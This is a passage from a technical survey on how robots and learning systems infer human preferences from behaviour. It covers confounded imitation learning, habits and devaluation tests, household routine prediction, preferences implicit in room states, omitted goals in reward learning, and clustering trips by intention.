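The policy's errors should average zero whatever the older history was. The policy uses the whole history $h_t$ because earlier behaviour may give evidence of what the person knows. For example, if wet days come in spells and the person walked on the pavement yesterday, the grass is more likely to be wet today.

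Their algorithm, DML-IL, works in two stages. It learns to predict the recent part of the history from the older part, and then trains the policy on these predicted histories instead of the real ones, which the noise has contaminated. Shao and colleagues prove that the reward lost compared with the expert is at most

$$T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta)$$

$T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the learning error. $\nu$ is larger when the instrument is weaker, and $c$ depends on the noise. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$, which measures how much of the expert's private information can't be inferred from the history.

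### How well the instruments worked

Shao and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on a ticket-pricing task and three walking and running robots. The robots had to match a changing target speed that the expert could see but that was missing from the data. Noise resembling wind affected both the robots' situation and their actions. Each method learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps.

DML-IL came closest to the expert in all four tasks. Behaviour cloning did about as badly as random action in the ticket task, and adding the history made little difference. ResiduIL, an earlier method that uses instruments but does not use the history to infer private information, fell between DML-IL and behaviour cloning. A robot therefore gained little from trying to infer what the expert knew unless it also dealt with the noise.

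The algorithm needs someone to tell it the noise horizon $k$. In a further test the true horizon was 10 steps, and Shao and colleagues gave the algorithm shorter ones. On their scale, 1 is the expert without noise and 0 is a random policy:

| Horizon the algorithm assumed | Running robot (Half Cheetah) | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
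| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The running robot's score held up under a moderate error but halved when the estimated horizon dropped from 6 steps to 5, while performance on ticket pricing declined steadily. Overestimating the horizon is safer, since an observation from further back is still unrelated to the noise. But it is also less closely related to the present, which makes it a weaker instrument. When the true horizon was 20 steps, DML-IL did little better than ResiduIL on ticket pricing.

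### What could go wrong in a real log

Noise is easier to handle when it ends quickly, as a gust of wind does. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver whose distraction lasts through several encounters with other traffic. The car's position a moment ago then cannot serve as an instrument, because the driver was already distracted. When they extended the noise in a simulation from two consecutive actions to three, methods designed for two performed significantly worse.

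Zeng and colleagues propose finding the horizon from the data. Their method takes an earlier situation as a candidate instrument, uses it to estimate the policy, and checks whether the part of the action the policy doesn't explain is independent of the candidate. If it isn't, the method tries a situation from further back.

Shao and colleagues, however, say that data generally can't verify the horizon. The two positions are compatible because Zeng and colleagues' test needs extra assumptions about the noise. They prove that if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, every candidate passes, valid or not. The test is worth running on a driving log, but a pass is weak evidence unless there is independent reason to believe the noise meets the test's assumptions.

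No test can find a valid instrument if the hidden cause never goes away. For example, a driver who is tired for a whole journey is as tired at the start of the log as at the end. Pooling many journeys doesn't help if the driver is equally tired throughout each one.

Both methods also assume that the noise adds to the action, as a crosswind does when it pushes a car sideways. The effect of distraction may instead depend on the situation. A distracted driver brakes late, which makes no difference on an empty road but matters a great deal behind a lorry that has just stopped. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit every field, and give the example of healthcare, where hidden causes often act in more complicated ways.

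A driver may also slow down because they remember seeing a child go behind a parked van ten seconds earlier. That old observation then affects the action directly, so it no longer qualifies as an instrument unless the model includes the driver's memory in $u^o_t$.

### When the person is the one who is mistaken

The person can also be wrong about what an action will do. Suppose the walker believes the route across the lawn ends at a locked gate. They expect they would have to turn back, making the trip nine minutes in all, so they take the pavement, which takes six. The gate is actually open, and the lawn route takes three minutes. The robot knows this and assumes the walker does too.

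As in the fence example, the robot has to work out whether the walker wants a short trip or enjoys a long one. It compares the six-minute route the walker took with a three-minute alternative, so after five walks its probability of "wants a short trip" has fallen from 0.50 to 0.01. If the robot knew that the walker believed the alternative took nine minutes, the same five walks would raise that probability to 0.99.

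*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats a person's apparent mistakes as nearly optimal behaviour under their own, possibly false, model of how actions change the world. The method infers that model from tasks where the goal is known and uses it to interpret behaviour where the goal is unknown. If someone running for a bus goes round the lawn, they clearly don't want a longer walk, so they may well think the gate is locked. The inference is only as good as the list of possible explanations, since someone who thinks the grass is forbidden would take the same route.

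A robot that works out that the walker is wrong to think the gate is locked can do better than copy the walker, because it can use the gate. But the robot's own map may be out of date, and a walker who knows the gate was locked this morning leaves the same log as one who wrongly believes it was, so the robot would have to try the gate to find out.

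## Habits and household routines

Suppose someone tells the walker that the gate is open after all. The walker now knows that crossing the lawn takes three minutes instead of six, and would like to save the time. The next morning, while thinking about work, they go round by the pavement as they have for ten years.

A robot that sees someone take a long walk out of habit would be wrong to infer that they love long walks. Discovering a hidden fact would not correct this error, because the walker already knows everything relevant. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which people choose for their consequences, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers and which persist even when people no longer want the result. Regularity alone doesn't make a habit. Someone who eats cereal at eight every day may simply want it then, and an observer can tell the difference only when the value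 of the outcome changes.

### The devaluation test

The standard test for a habit lowers the value of an outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes with it. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, describe a classic version by Adams, which has three steps:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food.
2. With the lever out of the way, the experimenter pairs the food with illness, so that the rats stop wanting it.
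3. The rats get the lever back.

Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while rats with extensive training kept pressing. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that such tests deliver no food in the last step. If they did, the animals could learn during that step that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and the test would measure this new learning instead.

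On the usual account, a rat that plans predicts that pressing the lever will produce food it no longer wants. A rat with a habit relies on a stored average of how well pressing has turned out before, which hasn't been updated since the rat stopped wanting the food. Using a stored average takes little effort and works well as long as the world stays the same.

Researchers can also devalue a food by letting animals fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of a liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. On some days they drank the flavour they had worked for and on others a different one, so fullness alone could not explain any difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

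The evidence for people is much weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rare success, in which people pressed keys for two foods and then ate one of them until they had had enough of it. After one day of training they pressed less for that food, but after three days they kept pressing for it. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, most people kept pressing after either amount of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

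Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with money, in which the devalued outcome cost participants some of their earnings. Most of the 107 students they analysed responded in a goal-directed way, and three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one. Students who had misunderstood the instructions about the loss were more likely to press in a habit-like way. People do have habits, though, and these appear in the laboratory when participants have to respond very fast.

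If Vázquez-Millán and colleagues are right, the researchers in the earlier studies mistook a preference for a habit, which is the reverse of the robot's mistake beside the lawn. A robot that dismisses every persistent routine as habit would repeat the researchers' mistake and override things that people want.

Household records rarely contain a clean devaluation test. Suppose a doctor tells a resident to give up sugar, and the resident keeps carrying the sugar bowl to the breakfast table. This could be a habit, but the bowl may be for a guest, or the resident may have decided to ignore the doctor, or may want both the sugar and the diet. To use the episode as a test, the robot would have to know what the resident now wants, which is what it was trying to infer.

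### A human model with a habit term

One simple way to add habit to the Boltzmann model is to weight each action by its habitual frequency. In short form, P(action) is proportional to habitual frequency × exp(value / temperature), or in full:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{h(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(Q_r(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} h(a' \mid s)\,\exp\left(Q_r(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

Here $h(a \mid s)$ is how often the person would take action $a$ in situation $s$ from habit alone. If all the frequencies are equal, they cancel and leave the ordinary Boltzmann model. Otherwise, habit works like a bonus added to the value of the more habitual actions. Suppose a walker's habitual frequency is 0.99 for the pavement and 0.01 for the grass. With a temperature of 1, the grass would have to be worth $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 points, more than the pavement for the walker to be equally likely to use either. If both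 surfaces are worth the same to the walker, a robot that leaves out $h$ will infer that the walker values the pavement about 4.6 points more.

The robot can't find $h$ just by counting past walks, because past walks also reflect past preferences. Someone who has always preferred the pavement leaves the same record as someone who uses it out of habit. The robot therefore needs an assumption about how common habits are.

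Return to the original lawn, where both surfaces serve equally well if the grass is allowed, and suppose there is a 30% chance that this walker takes the pavement from habit whatever the rule. That corresponds to a habitual frequency so close to 1 that they practically never step off it. Otherwise the walker has no habit and uses each surface half the time when the grass is allowed. The probability of five pavement walks is then 1 if the grass is forbidden, and if it is allowed it is

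$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 \approx 0.322$$

Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{5 pavement walks}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.322} \approx 0.76$$

The robot without a habit term reached 0.97 on the same evidence. With a habit term, more walks hardly raise the posterior, because the second term in the sum shrinks towards zero as their number grows, but the 0.3 stays. The posterior can therefore never rise above $1/1.3$, or about 0.77.

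This ceiling exists because one habit, like the unseen fence, could have produced every one of the walks. A fresh 30% chance each morning of taking the pavement out of distraction would average out, like the absent-minded walker's slips:

| Pavement walks | No habit | A separate 30% chance on each walk | One 30% chance covering all the walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
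| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.77 |

The ceiling depends only on how common the habit is beside lawns that people may cross. If the habit's frequency there were 10% instead of 30%, the ceiling would be 0.91. A habit may also outlast the rule that produced it. The walker may have learned to keep off the grass ten years ago, when walking on it was banned, in which case the robot's inference would have been right at the time.

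As with shared constraints, other people's walks help if they are independent. If three people each take the pavement five times, the probability of a ban rises to 0.97. It rises to only about 0.77 if one event, such as the council reseeding the lawn, could have given all three the habit.

Behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is more informative, because habits depend on familiar settings. If the walker comes home one day from a friend's house on the far side of the lawn and still goes round the grass, the morning habit can't easily explain it. One such walk would raise the robot's probability from 0.76 to 0.86, which a thousand more morning walks would not do.

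### How human observers allow for habit

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people expect others to act out of habit in the circumstances that produce habits. In their first experiment, 264 people looked at a map and predicted a commuter's route home. The commuter took the shortest route either twice or eight times, and then a new shortcut opened. The share of observers who expected the commuter to keep to the old route was 6% after two trips and 14% after eight.

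Observers probably underestimate how often people keep to a familiar route out of habit. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions of a route, most people missed half of the shortcuts that later became available. Observers' estimates came closer to this when researchers told them that a commuter might have formed a habit. The 51 people told this put the chance that the commuter would take the old route at about 0.3 after five days, and their estimates levelled off at about 0.5 with more repetition. Another 33 people answered the same questions without being told about habit, and their estimates did not rise significantly with the number of trips.

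Observers thought of habit more readily when the action was short and familiar. In the later experiments, a man starts a new job and learns that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Observers rated which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise, the right way):

| What observers knew about the man | Average rating |
|---|---|
| His doorknobs at home turn clockwise | 83 |
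| His doorknobs at home turn anticlockwise | 41 |
| Anticlockwise at home, and he is in a hurry | 33 |
| Anticlockwise at home, and he hesitates first | 64 |

Participants expected a man to make more mistakes when he had a meeting on his mind. Other participants read that he had turned a knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague. When his knobs at home turned that way, 32 out of 41 attributed the mistake to habit, while 27 out of 41 called it an accident when his home knobs turned the other way. A separate group rated his blame at 48 on a 100-point scale when habit could explain the mistake and 69 when it could not.

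A robot could use the same cues, since its logs may record how often someone has done something and whether they were rushing. But the observers knew which way the man's doorknobs at home turned, and a robot that works only at the office would not. The observers were also judging a fictional character, so the study measured what people believe about habits but not whether those beliefs are accurate. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute actions to habit less often than they should. If so, people who label recordings for a robot may pass this bias on to it.

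### How a robot learns a household's routine

This problem arises in household robots because much of the research on them uses regular behaviour as a guide to what people need. *FlowMaps* (2026), which predicts where objects will be in homes the system has never encountered, says that learning human habits lets robots move from following commands to helping unprompted. It uses "habits" to mean any regular pattern, whether the cause is habit in the psychologist's sense, a standing preference or an outside constraint such as a bus timetable. A robot that only predicts the pattern does not need to distinguish these causes.

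Much of this work follows the approach of *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (Patel and Chernova, 2022). The system represents a home as a graph that links each object to its location, such as a bowl to a cupboard. A neural network takes the current graph and the time of day and predicts the graph ten minutes later. The system repeats this step to predict further ahead. When it predicts that an object will be moved, the robot moves it first. If the bowl usually goes to the table at about eight, the robot takes it there a little earlier.

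Patel and Chernova simulated the households in their dataset, HOMER, instead of observing real ones. They asked 21 online workers at what hours they were likely to do each of 22 activities, and collected step-by-step scripts for the activities from 23 people. They grouped the answers into typical patterns, combined these into five households with 108 objects each, and generated 50 days of training data and 10 days of test data per household. HOMER therefore contains what people say they usually do, with random variation added, and probably omits any habits the workers were unaware of.

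With a half-hour window, the system predicted the right destination for 40.5% of the objects the simulated resident went on to use. It chose a wrong place for 3.8% and missed the remaining 55.7%. It also moved 0.8% of the objects the resident did not use. In each case, the correct answer was what the resident would have done without a robot.

Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, built the successor SLaTe-PRO, which also uses the history of the day and, where available, a label for the current activity. They tested it on a revised dataset, HOMER+, in which the resident sometimes has oatmeal instead of cereal. Their scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of the robot's predicted moves that the resident really made, and recall is the share of the resident's moves that the robot predicted. If a resident moves ten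 objects and the robot predicts eight moves, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the 2022 system, and 0.60 when it could ask the resident a question.

These scores largely reflect how consistently people time their activities. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.22 lower on activities whose starting times had a standard deviation of more than an hour than on those with a standard deviation of less than half an hour. The best result was 0.97, which every method scored on the toothpaste in one home, where the resident used it at almost the same time every day. This prediction has little practical use, because hardly anyone needs a robot to fetch their toothpaste.

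Hidden causes can interrupt a routine too. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) simulates homes in which a situation the robot can't observe, such as an illness, determines what the residents do each day. A robot that mistakes a week of flu for a new routine would keep bringing the resident's mug to the bedroom after they had recovered.

### Why a correct prediction is not a request for help

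In their 2026 paper, Patel and Chernova write down what a routine predictor leaves out. They measure a robot's benefit by comparing what happens with the robot to what the person would have done alone:

$$\text{benefit} = \Delta V - \Delta C$$

$\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals achieved, and $\Delta C$ is the change in the cost to people and the robot of achieving them. The cost to a person depends on preference as well as effort, because some people enjoy making their own coffee. A robot that simply carries out the action it predicts treats every action as having the same cost to the person, so it would take over making the coffee as readily as doing the washing-up.

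The simulated resident in their test, which the first section introduced, comes in two versions. The scripted resident follows the original routine and skips whatever the robot has already done. The adaptive resident, which a language model controls, can accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere more useful. Net actions saved are the actions that the resident skipped, minus the extra ones needed to undo the robot's work, as a share of the original routine:

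| System | Net actions saved, scripted resident | Net actions saved, adaptive resident |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| A robot that knows the recorded routine in advance | 51.3% | 44.4% |

STREAK's F1 score of 0.677 on the fixed record was slightly better than SLaTe-PRO's. With the adaptive resident, STREAK created about 1.6 extra actions for every action in the routine. The standard score therefore ranked the two systems in the wrong order for a resident who reacts.

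GAP, Patel and Chernova's own system, groups actions into goals such as making breakfast and estimates how often the resident accepts each placement. This gives it some evidence of whether help is welcome, which a record of the resident's behaviour alone can't provide. But the simulated resident still mostly follows the recorded routine, so if the resident took out the sugar bowl only from habit, the simulation would count the robot taking it out instead as a saving.

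A robot can also keep a habit going in its training data after the resident has dropped it. Patel and Chernova retrained the systems every five days on records that included the robot's own actions. If a robot trained this way puts the sugar bowl out each morning, it adds more examples of that to its data, even if the resident has stopped reaching for the bowl. When Patel and Chernova left out robot actions that the resident had rejected, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted resident. They attribute the drop to the filtered data no longer resembling the situations the robot would meet.

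Interviews give more direct evidence about which help people want. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) asked five adults aged 65 to 85 about household tasks, with 74 to 85 tasks per person. For each task, participants said whether they wanted the robot to do it now, do it later, remind them or leave it alone. Agreement between participants was low, with an average kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

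The five people's reasons show why watching them would not have been enough to learn what help they wanted. One person trusted the robot to mix cake batter from a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves. Someone who liked watering the plants but was usually too busy wanted the robot to do it on weekdays and give a reminder at weekends. Another was happy for it to put the pans away, but not while they were asleep. A record made before the robot arrived would show these people mixing, watering and putting away. Five people are too few to show how common each preference is, but they do show that people with the same routine can have opposite wishes about help.

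Researchers can label how a robot should help instead of treating the person's next action as the right answer. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* uses video of one person at a desk over five days, in which they eat cereal, work on a laptop and leave a used wet wipe behind. The researchers labelled each frame with the most natural way for a robot to help, or with no action. Throwing away the wipe can therefore count as correct even though the person never did it. But the labels still record an annotator's idea of natural help, and someone who leaves the wipe there every day may not care whether it is thrown away.

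### What the state of a room leaves out

A robot that has just arrived in a home hasn't seen the household's routines, but it can learn from the state of the rooms. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats that state as evidence of what people want, because they have already been acting there to suit themselves. In the paper's main example, a robot has to cross a room with an intact vase in its way. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase, but people have been walking through the room for some time, and if they didn't care about the vase, somebody would probably have broken it.

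The method compares how likely the present state $s_0$ would be under each reward function $r$. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories, $T$ steps long, that could have led to it:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\text{histories}} P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} P(a_t \mid s_t, r)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Inside the product, the first term comes from the human model and the second describes how actions change the room. In an invented example, people who don't care about the vase break it on one crossing in ten, and people who do care never break it. After 20 crossings, the vase survives in a careless household with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. If the robot starts from even odds, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the residents care about it to 0.89. If the vase stood in a far corner where nobody walks,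 it would survive in either household, and the robot would correctly learn nothing about whether they care.

Robots can be misled by things that stay put because nobody has dealt with them. Suppose a cardboard box has stood in the hall since the residents moved in. The robot assumes that anyone who minded the box would have a one-in-ten chance of moving it each time they passed. After 20 passes with the box still there, the calculation is the same as for the vase, and the robot is 89% sure that the residents want the box there. If the robot also allows a 30% chance that residents who mind the box have stopped noticing it, the probability falls to 72% and can't rise above 77%, however long the box remains. As in the pavement example, there is a ceiling because one lapse of attention can account for all of the box's time in the hall.

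A leftover habit can mislead the method in the same way. If someone still lays two places at breakfast after their partner has moved out, the table will look as if they want two places. And if a resident's usual path happens to curve round the vase, an intact vase is no better evidence that they care about it than one in the corner would be.

Some states are better evidence because they deteriorate unless someone maintains them. The neat row of shoes from the first section would be untidy within a day if nobody straightened it, and a houseplant stays healthy only if somebody waters it. A resident could do these things from habit, but neglect can't explain the results. A robot with information about which parts of a room need upkeep could give those parts more weight than the box in the hall.

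### First-person recordings of chores and work

Robot developers also train on video from cameras that people wear on their heads or carry as phones. The collections of 2025 and 2026 are large, and they differ in how close they come to ordinary behaviour:

| Collection | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | about 830 hours | 194 tabletop tasks, recorded with a headset that tracks the hands |
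| EgoVerse | 1,362 hours | 1,965 tasks by 2,087 people, from universities and companies |
| Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K | not given here | head-mounted video of manual labour |
| Open-AoE | about 2,000 hours | more than 8,000 tasks, filmed on smartphones in natural environments |
| EgoLive | not given here | home service, retail and other work in real settings |

EgoDex and EgoVerse look closest to intended demonstrations. *Zeva-Ego* (2026), which trains a robot model on both, calls EgoVerse a human demonstration dataset and the people in it demonstrators. EgoDex's fixed list of tabletop tasks also suggests that people were recorded doing assigned tasks. If someone stacks cups because it is the next task on a list, the recording shows how to stack cups but isn't evidence that the person wanted them stacked.

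The newer collections emphasise realism. *EgoLive* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, says that all its data come from unconstrained real-world settings, and that this improves diversity and ecological validity (how well data represent life outside the laboratory). *Open-AoE* (2026) describes video recorded by more than 500 contributors in natural environments. A natural setting doesn't establish why people acted as they did, since a contributor can carry out an assigned task in their own kitchen, and anyone wearing a camera for a robotics project may start to demonstrate the task while doing it.

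*HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of skilled work recorded on the job, compares the datasets by number of people and places, the two kinds of diversity that most of them report. *Zeva-Ego* sorts its human video by whether it includes measurements of the wearer's movements. Both are sensible ways to choose data for teaching a robot to use its hands, because someone who picks up a cup from habit still does it competently. They are less help in teaching a robot when to fetch the cup, since an engineer would also need to know whether the wearer wanted a drink, was serving a customer or was following a researcher's instructions.

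## Competing goals and conflicts within a person

A resident making tea for a guest may take the nearest cups to save a trip to the cupboard, put them on saucers to be polite, and skip warming the pot because a train leaves in half an hour. When a robot makes the tea next week, it has no tired legs to spare, the guest has gone home, and nobody has a train to catch. A reward function that explained the resident's behaviour perfectly would include all three goals, so it would still be a poor guide to what the resident wants from the robot. (Driving raises the same problem, because someone who drives fast when late may want a gentler ride as a passenger.)

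A robot makes a different mistake if its reward function has no term for one of these goals. It attributes the goal's influence on the person's behaviour to something else it can measure.

### Where the weight of an omitted goal goes

Suppose a guest in high heels is staying with the walker, and the two of them walk to the station together every morning, past several lawns of different sizes. Walking on the grass is allowed. The walker slightly minds the wear on the turf, and minds much more that the guest's heels sink in. Let $x$ be the metres of grass they cross and $z$ the guest's discomfort. The true value of a crossing is

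$$V = w_1 x + w_2 z$$

If the discomfort always equals $r$ times the distance, then $z = rx$ and

$$V = w_1 x + w_2 r x = (w_1 + r w_2)\,x$$

A robot that measures only the grass looks for a single weight on $x$, and the weight that fits every walk is $w_1 + r w_2$. With $w_1 = -0.2$, $w_2 = -2$ and $r = 0.5$, that is

$$-0.2 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -1.2$$

The robot concludes that the walker minds wearing out the grass six times as much as they do. More walks with the guest would only make the robot more confident in its estimate of $-1.2$. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the guest went barefoot and loved the grass, so that $w_2$ was $+2$, the estimate would be $+0.8$ and the robot would infer that the walker likes wearing out the grass.

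The wrong weight does no harm as long as $x$ and $z$ keep moving together. Suppose the way round by the pavement always costs 5 points in extra time:

| Situation | Grass $x$ | Discomfort $z$ | True value | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and guest cross a 10-metre lawn | 10 | 5 | −12 | −12 |
| Robot crosses the same lawn alone | 10 | 0 | −2 | −12 |
| Robot leads the guest down a cobbled alley | 0 | 4 | −8 | 0 |

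On the recorded walks, the robot correctly predicts that the pair will take the pavement. When it makes a delivery alone, it should cross the lawn, but it goes round. When it guides the guest, it should take the pavement, but it chooses the cobbles, because it has never learned that the guest's comfort matters.

If the guest came on every walk, adding a term for the guest would only replace the confounding with ambiguity, as with the fence. Weights of $-0.2$ and $-2$ would fit the data, but so would $-1.2$ and $0$, or $0$ and $-2.4$. A walk without the guest would help to distinguish between these pairs.

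Optimisation makes the problem worse because it can push a robot into situations where two quantities that were correlated in the training data no longer are. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on about 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot movements. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward increased as the spoon's distance in front of the mouth decreased, with positions behind the mouth counted as negative distances. This gave a spoon behind the patient's head a higher reward than one in the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the head.

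| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success using the learned reward | Success using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These robots had all the information they needed to work out the true reward, and a computer generated the comparisons from it, so hidden human goals can't explain the failures. Recording the guest's discomfort would therefore help only if the data also showed which of the two quantities mattered.

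### A robot that got worse with more feedback

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested what happens when a goal is missing from the robot's reward function. They simulated 500 people who felt differently about three features of a robot arm's movement: its distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two movements they preferred.

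One of the robots used DemPref, an existing method that assumes all the relevant features are given and learns only their weights. It did better than Mehta and Losey's own method when it had all three features, but when one was removed, its performance fell as it received more answers. Mehta and Losey explain that the robot treated answers about the missing feature as information about the other two. In another of their experiments, a robot arm whose only feature was the distance to its destination interpreted every correction as being about that distance, even when the simulated person was trying to keep a cup upright.

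The cause of this failure, a goal that influences choices but has no term in the reward function, can easily arise with incidental behaviour, but the decline may not appear. The robot's questions compared noisy movements to random destinations, so the missing feature could vary separately from the others. The guest's discomfort never varies separately from the grass, so a robot watching the walks would settle on $-1.2$ and predict them well, and an engineer checking those predictions would see no decline.

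The remedy applies less well here. Mehta and Losey replace the fixed list of features with a neural network that learns a reward from scratch, and the network did better than DemPref when a feature was missing. But their simulated people wanted the robot to respect all three features. A resident making tea has goals that the robot should ignore, and a flexible network could learn to take the nearest cup as readily as it learns to serve the tea hot.

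Feedback about the robot's own behaviour has an advantage here, because people can judge movements they can't demonstrate. Mehta and Losey imagine someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so their demonstrations stop short. That person can still say which of two robot movements to the far side is better. They could also say whether the robot should bother with saucers.

### Sorting trips by intention

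A person's goals also change from one trip to the next. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who is trying to get to the shop safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another. A robot that pools the two trips may learn to drive as if in a moderate hurry, which fits neither trip.

Their method groups trips by the reward function that best explains them. An engineer chooses the number of groups, $K$, and the algorithm starts with a random reward function for each. It then alternates between sorting the trips and inferring each group's rewards, like the method that separated travellers who prefer grass from those who prefer rocks. Each trip counts towards every group in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.

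If $\rho_j$ is the share of trips in group $j$ and $r_j$ is that group's reward function, that probability is

$$P(j \mid \text{trip}) \propto \rho_j \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, r_j)$$

Suppose a relaxed walker takes the pavement at 90% of lawns and a hurried one at 20%, and that both moods are equally common. On one trip, the walker takes the pavement at two lawns and cuts across a third. A relaxed walker would do this with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, and a hurried one with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$. There is therefore a 72% chance that the walker was relaxed on that trip and a 28% chance that they were hurried.

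In a small simulated grid with puddles, the algorithm received 12 routes, five from someone who avoided puddles and seven from someone who ignored them. It grouped the routes correctly and divided ambiguous ones between groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had set the number of groups, $K$, to 5, but the overestimate did no harm because the extra groups were copies. They also asked a person to drive a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding collisions or hitting every car. Grouping the drives worked better than pooling them or learning only from the latest one. However, the styles were deliberately exaggerated, and an ordinary person's driving varies less from day to day.

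The method needs a list of relevant features, a value for $K$ and a single intention per trip. Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that can add groups as needed to fit the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number of intentions, and allows rewards that are not simple weighted sums of features. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) groups trips by their features before running IRL, and proves that this gives a nearly optimal starting point if the kinds of behaviour are distinct enough. It also reports finding distinct driving styles in a large set of real GPS recordings.

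A wrong $K$ can worsen results more than it did in the puddle grid. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested an existing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on a simulated hopping robot with three kinds of behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that the groups match the true ones, the method scored 1.00 with $K = 3$, 0.58 with $K = 6$ and 0.42 with $K = 12$.

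Mone and colleagues' own method, CoMI-IRL, groups movements by similarity, without being told $K$, and only then infers a reward for each group. It matched or beat Ess-InfoGAIL's grouping in all five simulated tasks. In one, a jointed arm reached for six targets, and the method found twelve groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. They rightly count this as a discovery about the data, but the true reward depended only on the distance from fingertip to target. The twelve learned rewards also penalised the other elbow position, and on average they were further from the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's were with six groups (0.71 compared with 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match). Combining the two rewards for each target reduced the average to 0.54. A household robot that grouped behaviour this way could mistake the way a resident does something for part of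 their goal.

Intentions can also change partway through a trip. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, May 2026) uses a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what has happened and gives each intention a probability at every step. In an earlier method, the chance of switching depends only on the current intention, so the method can't represent someone who gives up after repeated setbacks. In a simulated test, an agent became more likely to abandon its goal each time it met a barrier, and the new model's estimates tracked this increase.

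Sheng and colleagues then applied the model to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze in the dark. It found three intentions, which they identify as seeking water, going home and exploring, and it predicted new recordings better than the earlier methods they tested. The names are plausible, but nobody knows the mice's true rewards, so the test shows only how well the model predicts behaviour. The researchers also chose the number of intentions, partly because the maze offered two obvious goals. In recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely, the model found four "intentions": approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These are stages of one task, and a person who wants to move a cup has the same goal during the first three.

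Labels make the sorting much easier. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) had demonstrators guide a robot arm across a cluttered table as a careful, normal or aggressive user. Their system identified the right type 99% of the time, but it learned from labelled examples, including movements meant to break each type's rules. A household record contains neither labels nor deliberate violations.

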